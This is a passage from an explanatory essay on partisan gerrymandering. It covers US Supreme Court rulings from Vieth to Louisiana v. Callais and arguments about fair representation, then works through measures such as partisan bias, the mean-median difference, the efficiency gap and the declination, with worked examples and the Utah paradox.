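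The argument has two limits. First, a map rarely settles an election by itself. Republicans lost the House badly in 2026 even though the new maps favoured them. So the losers' complaint is usually about a handicap, and a small handicap may not make a government illegitimate. Second, the argument is less clear when nobody intended the advantage. On Eguia's three islands, no one chose the winner in advance, but Party A's supporters face the same obstacle at every election and may not care that geography causes it.

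### Do parties have rights?

In *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), the challengers to a Pennsylvania map asked the Supreme Court to protect the ability of a majority of voters to elect a majority of representatives. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for four of the nine justices, replied that the Constitution guarantees equal protection "to persons, not equal representation in government to equivalently sized groups". In his view, Republicans and Democrats, like farmers or city dwellers, have no right to political strength in proportion to their numbers. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who cast the fifth vote against the challengers, agreed that nobody had yet proposed a workable standard but thought someone might.

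McGann and colleagues wrote their 2015 article largely to answer Scalia. Without invoking parties' rights, the proof about anonymity shows that a neutral system can't treat equally popular parties unequally without treating voters unequally. They also deny that a party is just another social group, since it makes no sense to say that Protestants won the House in the way that Democrats can win it. The majority party chooses the Speaker and has great influence over committees and the calendar, and would do so even if no voter felt any loyalty to a party.

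This is a good answer to Scalia if voters have an interest in the composition of the whole legislature. In *Gill v. Whitford* (2018), a challenge by Democratic voters to Wisconsin's Assembly map, the Supreme Court held that this interest wasn't enough to sue. All nine justices agreed that the challengers hadn't yet shown a right to sue. Chief Justice John Roberts explained that packing or cracking injures a voter in her own district, so she must show an injury there rather than rely on her party's statewide results. In a separate opinion, Kagan suggested that party members and organisations might instead sue over damage to their ability to work together across the state.

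The district-by-district view that McGann and colleagues had criticised was therefore decisive. It is convenient for judges, who need a particular person with a particular injury, but it fits gerrymandering badly, because a Republican legislature affects a Democrat in a district with ordinary lines as much as one in a packed district.

### Is any standard of fairness neutral?

In *LULAC v. Perry* (2006), the Texas case in which he objected to hypothetical election results, Kennedy was still looking for "a reliable measure of unconstitutional partisanship". He didn't find one, and the statewide claim of partisan gerrymandering failed. The Court did rule that one Texas district violated the Voting Rights Act by weakening Latino voters' power, so the ruling protected a minority group but not a party.

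In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), decided after Justice Kennedy retired, the U.S. Supreme Court closed the federal courts to claims of partisan gerrymandering. The case combined challenges to a North Carolina map that favoured Republicans and a Maryland map that favoured Democrats. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for a five-to-four majority that such claims "invariably sound in a desire for proportional representation", which the Constitution doesn't require.

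The word "invariably" is wrong, because a person can object to a map for being asymmetric while caring nothing for proportionality.

Roberts's other argument is stronger. Fairness might mean more competitive districts, a secure share of seats for each party, or lines that follow traditional criteria such as compactness. These aims conflict, and in a passage quoted by the Center for the Study of Federalism, Roberts called the choice between them "political, not legal". The philosophical arguments don't remove this problem. Van der Hout and McGann can derive majority rule from equal treatment, but only by using premises that a defender of districts may reject.

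Kagan answered that judges can recognise an extreme violation without choosing an ideal of fairness. The lower courts had asked whether officials intended to entrench their party and whether the map had a large effect, and they could compare the map with others that met the state's own criteria. This test would allow many maps. It also accepts whatever advantage a state's geography and lawful criteria give one party, so people who believe in symmetry will think it too weak.

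This reflects a disagreement about what courts are for. *Dirty Thinking About Law and Democracy in Rucho v. Common Cause* contrasts the majority's approach with a more modern one, in which judges enforce basic rules of fair play on the people who design elections. Roberts accepted that extreme gerrymandering can produce results that seem unjust, and he pointed to state constitutions and legislation as remedies. Someone can therefore agree with him about the role of federal judges and still think the North Carolina and Maryland maps were unfair. In practice, however, many of the legislators who would have to adopt those remedies owe their seats to the current district lines.

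### What if some values are better than others?

Equal treatment can seem misguided if some values are better than others. Counting a racist's vote like anyone else's gives racist policies a chance of winning, and a system tilted against racists might produce better laws. John Stuart Mill accepted reasoning of this kind in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he proposed giving extra votes to educated people.

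Mill's scheme at least breaks anonymity openly and for a stated reason, so people can argue about whether education improves political judgement. A gerrymander gives extra weight to whichever party draws the map. In 2025 that meant Republicans in Texas and Democrats in California, and winning a state legislature is poor evidence of having better values. Even someone who knows which values are best would need a method that reliably favours them. A constitution can forbid intolerable outcomes directly by protecting rights, and votes can count equally on everything else.

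This won't persuade people who think that good results are the only purpose of a voting system. For them, a dependable tilt towards justice would be an improvement. But whoever chooses the tilt already has a side in the disagreement that the vote is supposed to settle. This is a reason to distrust the tilt, and a strong one whenever the people drawing the district lines are also candidates, but it doesn't prove that the tilt would be wrong.

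### Districts that protect minorities

Under majority rule, a majority may use its power to oppress everyone else. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey raise this problem in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) and propose that people should have power in proportion to their stakes in a decision. That would also break anonymity, since some people have more at stake than others, but the extra weight wouldn't depend on which side a person took.

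Partisan symmetry does little for a group that always loses. Suppose a racial minority makes up a third of the voters in each of a state's six districts, and everyone votes for candidates of their own race. The majority wins all six seats. The map is still symmetric, because the minority would win all six if it made up two thirds of each district. A party can hope to grow that large by changing people's minds, but a racial minority usually can't, so it gains little from a guarantee about what would happen if it were larger. The argument that losers may win next time fails for such a group for the same reason.

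Protective grouping is meant to solve this by drawing some districts in which the minority is a majority. If each district has 100 voters, the state has 200 minority voters. Placing 55 of them in each of two districts would win the group two seats. Placing 90 in each would win the same two seats but leave the group with much less influence in the other four districts. McGann and colleagues note that in *Georgia v. Ashcroft* (2003) Justice Sandra Day O'Connor allowed for this trade-off, weighing influence in many districts against near-certain victory in a few.

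Protective districts give a minority a voice but can't by themselves prevent oppression, because a minority with two of six representatives can still lose every vote in the legislature. Bloks makes a different criticism, calling these districts "merely palliative" because they leave the underlying inequality of geographic districts in place.

For decades, Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act required districts with a racial minority as the majority in some places. Under *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), challengers had to show that a minority was large and compact enough to form a district majority, that its members voted together, and that the white majority usually voted as a bloc to defeat the minority's candidates. They didn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

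About a third of Louisiana's people are Black. After a federal judge found in 2022 that the state's congressional map probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, the legislature made a second of the state's six districts majority-Black. Other voters sued, and in *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court held that the new district was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026). Oyez, a website about the Court, explains that a state needs a compelling reason to sort voters by race. Louisiana's only reason was compliance with Section 2, and the majority decided that Section 2 hadn't required the district.

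Justice Samuel Alito's opinion in *Louisiana v. Callais*, reprinted in edited form by Barnett and Blackman (2026), opens by claiming that lower courts had turned Section 2 against the Constitution it was meant to enforce. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary, a state is now liable only when the evidence supports "a strong inference" of intentional racial discrimination, and it may still draw lines for partisan advantage. PBS Wisconsin called the ruling an about-face from a 2023 decision that had led to a second Black representative for Alabama. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority both times.

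NTD's *Supreme Court Restricts Race-Based Redistricting in Louisiana Case* reports that Justice Clarence Thomas welcomed the end of what he saw as a racial entitlement to roughly proportional representation. Justice Kagan, joined by two colleagues, accused the majority of using *Rucho* as a "cudgel" against minority voters. Like Scalia in *Vieth*, Thomas denies that groups are entitled to seats in proportion to their size. There is also a serious moral case against having officials sort citizens by race.

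Kagan worries about the combined effect of the two rulings. Where most Black voters are Democrats and most white voters are Republicans, a map that cracks Democrats will also crack Black voters. The legislature can say it was targeting Democrats, which *Rucho* permits, and challengers must then produce strong evidence that it was targeting race. A party may now group voters to help itself, but a legislature that groups them to protect a racial minority faces the strictest test in constitutional law. A rule against favouring groups would be more even-handed if it also restrained parties.

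Protective districts favour a particular group, so they need a justification that wouldn't also justify a party's gerrymander. The old *Gingles* conditions provide most of that justification. Louisiana's second district brought Black voters' share of the seats up to roughly their share of the population, whereas a party that gerrymanders typically aims for more than its share. The conditions also identify people who lose repeatedly because others vote as a bloc against them. A party that has lost a few elections can try to change its policies or candidates, and it has no comparable claim to special district lines.

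## How is partisan unfairness measured?

A court or commission that wants to limit partisan advantage needs a way to measure it. *A Comparison of Partisan-Gerrymandering Measures* (Warrington 2018) tested fourteen proposed measures, many of them variants of one another. Partisan bias, the mean-median difference, the efficiency gap and the declination cover the main ideas.

The two maps of the five-district state can serve as test cases. Party A has 52% of the vote on both. On Map 1, its district percentages are 85, 45, 45, 43 and 42, and it wins one seat. On Map 2, they are 58, 56, 54, 47 and 45, and it wins three. For every measure below, a positive value means that the map favours A, so some signs are reversed from the original definitions.

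### The seats-votes curve

Testing a map for partisan symmetry requires the whole *seats-votes curve*, S(V), which gives the seat share a party would win at each possible vote share V. The map is symmetric if S(V) = 1 − S(1 − V) for every V.

Gary King and Robert Browning defined symmetry in these terms in 1987, in a study of congressional elections, and estimated the curve with a formula:

ln(S / (1 − S)) = α₀ + α₁ × ln(V / (1 − V)).

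Each logarithm is zero when the share inside it is one half. If α₀ is zero, a party with half of the votes can expect half of the seats, and the curve is symmetric at every vote share. A positive α₀ gives the party an advantage. The parameter α₁ controls how strongly seats respond to votes. With α₀ at zero, an α₁ of 1 makes seats proportional to votes, and larger values give the winner more than a proportional share of seats.

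States usually hold only about five elections between censuses, so a curve fitted to one map's results rests on very few points. Analysts can instead draw a curve from a single election by assuming *uniform swing*, an assumption that goes back to David Butler's work on British elections in 1951. They add the same number of percentage points to a party's vote in every district and count the seats again. For example, raising A's overall vote from 52% to 57% on Map 1 gives it 90%, 50%, 50%, 48% and 47% in the five districts. Two districts are now tied, and with any further gain A would win three seats instead of one. Repeating this at every level of support gives the following curves.

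| Seats for A | Vote share A must exceed on Map 1 | Vote share A must exceed on Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 44% |
| 2 | 57% | 46% |
| 3 | 57% | 48% |
| 4 | 59% | 55% |
| 5 | 60% | 57% |

Map 1 is asymmetric. A wins one seat with 52% of the vote, but if B had 52%, A would still win one seat and B would win four.

How far we can trust these curves depends on whether real swings are uniform. Stephanopoulos and McGhee argue in *Partisan Gerrymandering and the Efficiency Gap* that they often aren't. In the 2006 House elections, the average swing to the Democrats in contested districts was 4.2 points, but swings in individual districts ranged from 19 points against them to 35 points towards them.

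Katz and colleagues tested the assumption on seat totals instead. For 646 state legislative elections, they predicted the new seat share by applying the statewide swing equally to every district's result from the previous election under the same map. The median error was zero, and half of the predictions fell between about 2.5 points too high and 2.1 points too low. Larger swings didn't make the predictions noticeably worse.

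Both findings can be right, because districts that swing too much in one direction offset districts that swing too much in the other. This works best with many districts, and Katz and colleagues included only chambers with at least 20. In a state with five districts, one unusual candidate can change who wins a fifth of the seats.

In 1994, Andrew Gelman and King relaxed the assumption. In their model, districts move together on average, but each also has its own random movement, and the analyst can account for factors such as whether an incumbent is running. The model produces an expected seat share with a margin of error instead of a curve that jumps from one seat to the next. Grofman and King recommended this version for use in court.

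Katz and colleagues later stated two assumptions that the earlier work had left implicit. The rules and coalitions that turn votes into seats must not change with the election result, and either party must conceivably be able to win. If one party could never reach 50% of the vote, nobody could say how many seats it would win with that share under the map.

### Partisan bias

Partisan bias is the size of a map's departure from symmetry. At a vote share V, it is

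β(V) = ½ × {S(V) − [1 − S(1 − V)]}.

The expression in braces is the seat share A would win with V of the votes minus the share B would win with the same votes. Half of this difference is the fraction of seats that would have to change hands to make the two shares equal, since each seat that moves subtracts one from A's total and adds one to B's. Analysts most often measure bias at a tied vote, where the formula reduces to S(½) − ½.

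To tie the vote in the example, we subtract two points from A in every district. On Map 1, A then has 83%, 43%, 43%, 41% and 40% of the vote. It wins one seat in five, or 20%, so the partisan bias is −30 points. On Map 2, A has 56%, 54%, 52%, 45% and 43% and wins three seats, or 60%, so the bias is +10 points.

The second figure looks worse than it is, because two parties can't divide five seats equally. Unless a district is tied, the smallest possible bias is ten points in either direction. Map 2's bias also changes with the vote share at which we measure it. It is +10 points just above 50% and zero at 53%. At 54.5% it is −10 points, because B would win four seats with that share and A would win only three.

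Katz and colleagues therefore warn that the bias at a tied vote is a good summary only if it resembles the bias at other likely vote shares. One alternative is to average the bias over a plausible range of vote shares. Between 50% and 55%, the average is still −30 points on Map 1 but only +2 on Map 2, which describes both maps more accurately.

### The mean-median difference

The mean-median difference is a party's vote share in its median district minus its average vote share across all districts. PlanScore's *Mean-Median Difference* credits Michael McDonald and Robin Best with making a fuller case for the measure, which they applied to six gerrymandering disputes in 2015. On Map 1, A has 45% in the median district and 52% on average, so the difference is −7 points. On Map 2, A has 54% in the median district and the same average, so the difference is +2 points.

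The median district matters because a party that wins it and every district where it is stronger has a majority of the seats. Packing raises a party's average without helping it in the median district. Under uniform swing, the mean-median difference measures the resulting handicap in votes. A needs 57% of the vote for a majority on Map 1, seven points more than half, but only 48% on Map 2. *Don't Trust A Single Gerrymandering Metric* (2024) gives the example of a party that averages 40% of the vote but has 50% in the median district, so it can win half of the seats.

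*Partisan Metrics* (2018), a set of notes for a mathematics course, relates the mean-median difference to partisan bias. On a graph with votes along the bottom and seats up the side, a symmetric curve passes through the centre, where both shares are one half. Partisan bias is the vertical distance between the centre and the actual curve, and the mean-median difference is the horizontal distance.

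One example in the notes is New Mexico's three congressional districts in 2016, where Republicans received 34.9%, 62.7% and 37.6% of the vote. With half of the statewide vote, they would have won only one of the three seats, a bias of about 17 points against them. They would have needed more than 57% of the statewide vote to win a second seat.

Ten points is a large mean-median difference by historical standards. PlanScore, a website that scores district maps, illustrates the measure with Georgia's 2006 congressional map, where the median was 11 points above the mean for Republicans, and Kentucky's 1972 map, where it was 10 points above the mean for Democrats.

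Katz and colleagues proved that the mean-median difference is a sound estimate of the extra vote share, beyond 50%, that a party needs to win half the seats. It is less informative about seats. A difference of zero implies no partisan bias at a tied vote, but a party could lose many seats or very few from a difference of seven points, depending on how many districts have vote shares between the median and the mean.

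A mean-median difference of zero also gives no information about the rest of the curve. In Katz and colleagues' example, Democrats receive 48%, 49%, 49%, 49%, 59%, 61%, 65%, 65%, 65% and 90% of the vote in ten districts. The mean and the median are both 60%. Democrats win six seats with that 60%, but under uniform swing Republicans would win nine with the same share.

### The efficiency gap

Partisan bias and the mean-median difference both depend on an imagined election. McGhee wanted a measure based on the votes people actually cast, and in 2014 he proposed one he called "relative wasted votes". He and Stephanopoulos renamed it the efficiency gap.

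They count a vote as wasted if it went to a losing candidate, or if it went to a winner who already had enough votes to win. Cracking wastes votes in the first way and packing in the second. The efficiency gap is the difference between the parties' wasted votes, divided by the total number of votes. The calculation below subtracts A's wasted votes from B's, so positive values favour A.

| | A's losing votes | A's surplus votes | A's wasted votes | B's wasted votes | Efficiency gap |
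|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 175 | 35 | 210 | 40 | (40 − 210) / 500 = −34% |
| Map 2 | 92 | 18 | 110 | 140 | (140 − 110) / 500 = +6% |

The surplus here is every vote above 50, a simplification Stephanopoulos and McGhee also use. If we counted the 51st vote as necessary, Map 1's gap would be −34.6%.

We can calculate these figures much more quickly if turnout is the same in every district. Suppose each of n districts has T voters, and A's vote share in one of them is v.

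If A loses the district, it wastes all vT of its votes and B wastes its surplus of (½ − v)T, so B's waste minus A's is (½ − 2v)T.

If A wins the district, A wastes (v − ½)T votes and B wastes all (1 − v)T of its votes. The difference is now (3/2 − 2v)T, which is the earlier expression plus T.

So every district contributes (½ − 2v)T, and each district that A wins adds a further T. Adding up all n districts and dividing by the nT votes gives ½ − 2V + S, which we can rearrange as

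efficiency gap = (S − ½) − 2 × (V − ½).

On Map 1, this is (0.2 − 0.5) − 2 × 0.02 = −0.34. On Map 2, it is (0.6 − 0.5) − 2 × 0.02 = +0.06. Map 2's result is the closest to zero possible with five seats and 52% of the vote.

The efficiency gap is zero, its ideal value, only when S − ½ = 2 × (V − ½). By this standard, each extra percentage point of the vote should bring two extra points of seats. A party with 55% of the vote should have 60% of the seats, and a party with 75% should have all of them. Stephanopoulos and McGhee consider this an advantage. Earlier scholars had accepted that district elections give the winner a bonus, but had offered no standard for how large it should be.

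The factor of two comes from their decision to count a surplus vote and a losing vote as equally wasteful. Warrington compares versions that count surplus votes differently. If each surplus vote counts λ times as much as a losing vote, the same derivation gives an ideal of S − ½ = (1 + λ) × (V − ½). Counting only losing votes (λ = 0) makes proportionality the ideal. Some critics would measure the winner's surplus from the loser's total rather than from 50%, which doubles the surplus (λ = 2) and makes the ideal three-for-one.

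None of these choices is obviously correct. A candidate who wins by 60 votes to 40 has a surplus of 10 if the extra voters would otherwise have backed the opponent, or nearly 20 if they would have stayed at home. Warrington notes that American elections have often produced two to three points of seats for each point of votes, so a two-for-one ideal is at least realistic. But it is a stricter standard than partisan symmetry, which doesn't specify how large the winner's seat bonus should be.

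*Quantifying gerrymandering using the vote distribution* (Warrington, 2017) describes a related objection from a judge who dissented in the Wisconsin case before it reached the Supreme Court. The judge complained that a test based on the efficiency gap would require proportional representation. Taken literally, this is mistaken, because a party with 60% of the votes and 60% of the seats has an efficiency gap of −10%, so the measure counts an exactly proportional result as unfair to the larger party. The judge had a point, though, because the measure does prescribe a particular relationship between vote share and seat share, which the Constitution doesn't mention.

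### The declination

Warrington designed the declination to detect packing and cracking without prescribing an exchange rate. He first orders the districts by A's vote share. He argues that if nobody drew the lines for partisan reasons, there is no more reason for the pattern to change suddenly at 50% than at 40% or 56%. A gerrymander makes 50% special because its designer wants one party to lose many districts with just under 50% of the vote and win a few with far more.

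The declination measures the resulting bend as an angle. On a graph of the ordered districts, Warrington marks the average of the districts A lost and the average of those it won. He then draws a line from each mark to the place on the 50% line where the two groups meet. The steepness of a party's line is its average winning margin, m, divided by its share of the seats, s. A steep line means that the party is winning few seats by wide margins. With angles in degrees and positive values favouring A,

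declination = [arctan(m_B / s_B) − arctan(m_A / s_A)] / 90.

The result always lies between −1 and 1.

On Map 1, A wins its one district by 70 points and has 20% of the seats. Its ratio is 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5, which gives an angle of 74.1 degrees. B wins four districts by an average of 12.5 points and has 80% of the seats. Its ratio is 0.125 / 0.80 = 0.156, which gives an angle of 8.9 degrees. The declination is (8.9 − 74.1) / 90, or about −0.72.

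On Map 2, A wins three districts by an average of 12 points, and B wins two by an average of 8. Both ratios are 0.2, so the two lines form one straight line and the declination is zero.

Multiplying the declination by half the number of districts gives a rough estimate of how many seats the unfairness affects. For Map 1, that is 1.8 seats, compared with 1.7 from the efficiency gap and 1.5 from partisan bias. The three measures are calculated quite differently but give similar results here, although they sometimes disagree even on which party a map favours.

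The declination is undefined when one party wins every seat, because the other party has no winning margin to average. In Warrington's historical data, this happened in 63% of elections for two seats and 32% of those for four, but in only about 1% of elections for seven or more.

### How large is too large?

A score of −34% is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores usually vary. Warrington calculated each measure for 1,166 congressional and state elections since 1972, all with at least seven seats and at least one winner from each party. The averages were all close to zero, so scores on different measures can be compared using their standard deviations, which describe the typical distance from the average.

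| Measure | Map 1 | Map 2 | Standard deviation in past elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan bias | −30 points | +10 points | 9 points |
| Mean-median difference | −7 points | +2 points | 4 points |
| Efficiency gap | −34% | +6% | 7% |
| Declination | −0.72 | 0 | 0.20 |

By this scale, Map 2 is ordinary on every measure. Map 1 is nearly five standard deviations from zero on the efficiency gap and more than three on partisan bias and the declination, but less than two on the mean-median difference. The comparison makes both maps look a little more extreme than they are, since scores vary more when there are only five seats.

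Stephanopoulos and McGhee used a similar history to propose a legal test. They modeled it on the Supreme Court's rule that a state must justify a legislative map if its districts' populations differ by more than 10%. They calculated efficiency gaps from 1972 to 2012 for congressional elections in states with at least eight districts, and for elections to the lower houses of state legislatures. Over the whole period, the median gap was close to zero, and neither party had much of an advantage. But the average size of the gap, ignoring direction, rose from 0.94 seats per congressional map in the 1970s and 1980s to 1.58 in 2012. For state houses, it rose from 4.76% to 6.07%.

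"Partisan Gerrymandering and the Efficiency Gap" proposed thresholds of two seats for a congressional map and 8% for a state house map. Congressional gaps are measured in seats because every state's delegation sits in the same House, and an 8% gap amounts to far more seats in California than in Connecticut. About 14% of past congressional results and 12% of past state house results exceeded these thresholds.

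A map over the threshold would be presumptively unlawful. The state could defend it by showing that a legitimate policy or the distribution of its voters made the gap unavoidable. The challengers could respond with a map that met the same goals with a smaller gap.

These thresholds identify unusual maps, but there is no evidence in the data that unfairness begins at 8%. Stephanopoulos and McGhee also considered 10%, which would have flagged only the worst 5% of state house results. The historical record isn't a neutral baseline either, because it includes past gerrymanders. If most states had gerrymandered heavily, an 8% gap would have looked normal.

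The second part of their test matters more than the exact number. A map's efficiency gap in one election only weakly predicts its gap in the next, so they would condemn a map only if its gap was unlikely to reach zero while the map was in use. They check this by shifting the vote in each direction by up to 7.5 points for Congress and 5.5 for a state house, based on past swings over a decade. In 2012, seven congressional maps had gaps of at least two seats, all in the Republicans' favour. Only the maps of Florida, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia would still be condemned after this check.

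A variant of Map 1 shows why the check matters. If A's percentages were 68, 48, 48, 48 and 48, it would still have 52% of the vote and one seat, so the efficiency gap would still be −34%. But if A then gained three points in every district, it would win all five seats and the gap would be +40%. As a state house map, Map 1 would fail the test because no shift of up to 5.5 points brings its gap to zero, while the variant would pass.

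Map 1 would pass as a congressional map, however, because its gap of 1.7 seats is below the two-seat threshold, which is poorly suited to small states. The check also relies on hypothetical elections, which the efficiency gap was meant to avoid, although the shifts are usually smaller than those needed to calculate partisan bias.

Simon Jackman, a political scientist who testified for the challengers in Wisconsin, proposed a lower threshold of 7% for the first election under a state legislative map. He also based his threshold on durability, because maps that began with a gap of that size had tended to keep favouring the same party.

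Warrington looked for similar evidence about the declination, after adjusting it for the number of districts. When the adjusted figure exceeded 0.47 in either direction, the advantage stayed with the same party for the whole decade in more than 80% of cases. Map 1's adjusted figure is about −0.58, so the advantage would probably last, but Warrington deliberately did not specify how large a declination should be illegal.

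### What the measures need and what they ignore

All four measures depend on how many people in each district support each party, which election returns don't always show. When a candidate runs unopposed, the official result may be 100%, but the other party still has supporters. Stephanopoulos and McGhee found that in 95% of the state legislative districts where Democrats had run unopposed, Republicans received at least 12% of the vote when they did compete. Analysts therefore estimate how a contested race would have turned out, usually from presidential results or other elections in the same district. In some states they must do this for as many as two thirds of the seats, so a large part of the score can depend on the estimates.

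When turnout differs between districts, a party's average share across districts can differ from its share of all the votes, and the short formula for the efficiency gap no longer matches a direct count of wasted votes. Katz and colleagues prefer the average across districts because a map-maker can fill a district's population quota with people who favour the other party but seldom vote, and weighting districts by turnout would hide the effect.

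Each measure also leaves out much of the information in the returns. Under uniform swing, partisan bias at a tied vote depends only on the number of districts where A's vote share is above its average, so it doesn't reflect which party won each district. Neither does the mean-median difference. With equal turnout, the efficiency gap depends only on the statewide totals of votes and seats, so it is the same for Map 1 and its variant. The declination uses each party's average winning margin but not how the margins vary around that average.

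More fundamentally, none of these calculations uses the map, where people live, what the law required or what the map-maker intended. On Eguia's three islands, where A has 90%, 30% and 30% of the vote, the partisan bias and the efficiency gap are both about −17 points, the mean-median difference is −20 points and the declination is about −0.40. All four show a clear disadvantage for A, although the district lines follow the coast.

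Warrington accepts that vote totals can show only that a map treats the parties unequally, and that explaining why requires other evidence. He attempted a rough correction for the effect of geography on Pennsylvania's congressional map in 2012. Earlier research suggested that geography alone might give Republicans an extra 8% of the seats there, which would account for about 0.23 of an adjusted declination of 0.76 in their favour. The remainder is still large, but its accuracy depends on that estimate of geography's effect.

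## Why do the measures disagree, and can they be gamed?

Suppose a party has 40% of the vote in a state with five equal districts. The table shows two possible maps. A negative score again means that the map disadvantages the party.

| | Party's percentage in each district | Seats | Mean-median difference | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 3 | 45, 42, 40, 38, 35 | 0 | 0 | −30% |
| Map 4 | 60, 38, 36, 34, 32 | 1 | −4 points | −10% |

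The mean-median difference rates Map 3 as perfectly fair and Map 4 as tilted against the party. The efficiency gap ranks Map 4 as fairer than Map 3. The party's supporters would presumably also prefer Map 4, because it gives them one representative and Map 3 gives them none.

The two measures use different information. Both maps have the same vote share, so their efficiency gaps differ only because of the extra seat, and one seat out of five changes the gap by 20 points. The mean-median difference doesn't depend on seats. To win a seat on Map 4, the party needs a district far above its 40% average, and the additional votes there have to come from the other districts, which lowers the median to 36%. For a party with half of the vote, this pattern would suggest packing. But a party with 40% can't win a seat unless its voters are concentrated somewhere. It could win one and keep the mean-median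 difference at zero, for example with 51%, 43%, 40%, 37% and 29%, but only if it were extremely weak in one district.

Partisan bias on Map 4 depends on the vote share at which it is measured. At a tied vote, the party would win only one of the five seats, so the bias is −30 points. At its actual 40% of the vote, the party wins one seat, while its rival would win none with the same share, so the bias is +10 points. Map 4 therefore helps the party in the actual election but would hurt it in a close one. The declination is −0.27 on Map 4 and undefined on Map 3, where the party wins no seats.

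### The Utah paradox

Utah has four congressional districts and a Democratic minority much like the party in this example. In *Implementing partisan symmetry*, DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues (2021) used a computer to draw 100,000 congressional plans for the state, with connected, compact districts of nearly equal population. For each plan, they used precinct votes from the 2016 US Senate race to count the seats each party would win and calculate the plan's symmetry scores. They wanted to find out which combinations of seats and scores a map-maker could achieve, and didn't claim that the plans were a representative sample.

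The Republican candidate had 71.55% of the two-party vote. About 94% of the plans gave Republicans all four seats, and the other 5,734 gave Democrats one. All of those 5,734 had a mean-median difference of more than 3.4 points and a partisan bias of at least 25 points, both in the Republicans' favour. The plans with nearly perfect scores all gave Democrats no seats. A map that gives Democrats a seat is therefore scored as a Republican gerrymander, while one that gives them none can be scored as fair, a result DeFord and colleagues named the Utah paradox.

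Arithmetic explains the result for the mean-median difference. With four districts, the median is the average of the middle two, so it exceeds the overall average of 71.55% exactly when the outer two average less than that. If Democrats win a district, Republicans have at most 50% there, so avoiding a pro-Republican score would require the other outer district to be at least 93.1% Republican. That is impossible in Utah, where even a district built from the state's most Republican precincts, connected or not, would be only 88.8% Republican.

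DeFord and colleagues also proved a general theorem about what symmetry requires under uniform swing. Let m be party A's average share across the districts, a its share in its strongest district and b its share in its weakest. As its support rises, A wins its first seat when its average passes ½ + m − a. B's strongest district is A's weakest, so B wins its first seat when B's average passes ½ − m + b. Symmetry requires the two thresholds to be equal, which means that

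a + b = 2m.

The same argument applies to A's second strongest and second weakest districts, and so on towards the middle. A map is therefore symmetric at every vote share exactly when its district percentages are balanced around their average. Percentages of 37, 47, 57 and 67 are balanced, but would not be if the 67 were changed to 60. Map 3 is also symmetric, since 45 and 35 average 40, and so do 42 and 38.

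DeFord and colleagues think the theorem makes it harder to regard symmetry as essential to fairness, because a perfect score is just a rule about the spacing of a few numbers. That seems too harsh, since this spacing ensures that equal votes bring equal seats if swings are uniform. But the theorem does show how heavily the test relies on uniform swing, which makes little sense in Utah. Exchanging the parties' vote shares there would take a swing of 43 points, which would leave Republicans with no votes in 199 of the state's 2,123 precincts.

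### Do symmetry measures work in competitive states?

Defenders of partisan symmetry had anticipated part of this problem. Grofman and King wrote in 2007 that they would apply symmetry only in potentially competitive places, and suggested that this could mean states where each party gets between 40% and 60% of the vote. Utah falls well outside that range. The restriction avoids the paradox, but it also rules out many other states, since DeFord and colleagues found that only about half of the states had a recent Senate result within the range.

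It doesn't rebut their results for Texas and North Carolina, which are both inside the range. In Texas they used the 2012 Senate race, which the Republican won with 58% of the vote. More than 98% of their plans gave Republicans between 22 and 27 of the 36 seats. Among the 879 plans whose mean-median difference was almost exactly zero, plans with 28 or more Republican seats were over twice as common as in the whole set. Many of the plans that gave Democrats the most seats scored as large Republican gerrymanders.

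North Carolina was closer still, with 53% for the Republican in the 2016 Senate race. The mean-median difference did better there, and was usually higher on the maps with the most Republican seats. But the computer found hundreds of maps with near-perfect symmetry scores on which Republicans won 10 of the 13 seats. The legislature had aimed for the same split in the map that reached the Supreme Court in *Rucho*. The computer even found symmetric maps with 11 Republican seats, and a map-maker needs only one such map to game the score.

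DeFord and colleagues turned this into a recipe. Suppose A has 53% of a state's votes, and turnout in the districts A wins is 20% lower than in the districts it loses. A can then average 55% across ten districts by arranging them as follows:

- three districts with 26% of the vote
- four districts with 55%
- three districts with 84%

These percentages are symmetric around 55%, so the map passes every symmetry test. A wins seven of the ten seats, all by at least ten points. The efficiency gap does detect this advantage. Counting wasted votes directly gives about +9%, slightly above the 8% limit that Stephanopoulos and McGhee proposed for state legislatures.

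A believer in symmetry can answer that this map is fair because B would also win seven seats if it averaged 55%. DeFord and colleagues accept that this position is coherent but point out that it sets aside the standard definition of a gerrymander, a plan designed to maximise a party's seats. A also drew the lines knowing roughly how popular it was. For B to win seven seats, A's support would have to fall by more than five points in every district, which may not happen while the map is in use. B therefore gains less than the symmetry suggests from equal treatment at a vote share that neither party expects.

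### Objections to the efficiency gap

The efficiency gap uses actual seats, so it avoids the Utah paradox. But Mira Bernstein and Moon Duchin (2017), in *A Formula Goes to Court*, objected that its two-for-one ideal penalises proportional results. Stephanopoulos and McGhee can reply that American elections have often given the winner a bonus of about that size, but this won't satisfy anyone who thinks 60% of the votes should earn 60% of the seats.

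When a party wins more than 75% of the vote, its efficiency gap cannot be zero. A party that wins 80% of the vote and every seat has a gap of −10%, as if the map were biased against it. The measure's creators accept that it may not apply in states where one party consistently wins more than 75%.

Bernstein and Duchin also pointed out that the efficiency gap can be zero even when every race is a landslide. When a candidate wins a district by 75 votes to 25, the loser's 25 votes and the winner's surplus of 25 both count as wasted. A state where each party won half the districts by that margin would therefore have an efficiency gap of zero. This is true, but it is a weak objection to the measure, because the two parties in that state are equally well off and a lack of competition is a different problem from partisan advantage.

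A more serious problem is that the efficiency gap is unstable. When one close seat changes hands, the gap moves by almost exactly one divided by the number of districts, or 25 percentage points in Utah, which has four. In a five-district state with a tied vote, the smallest possible gap is 10% in either direction, so every map would exceed an 8% limit. Stephanopoulos and McGhee avoid this by setting the congressional limit at two seats and by checking how the gap changes when votes shift. Another remedy is to average over many elections. Christopher Warshaw, a political scientist who testified against Utah's map, calculated each plan's efficiency gap for a range of statewide races from five election years and reported the weighted average.

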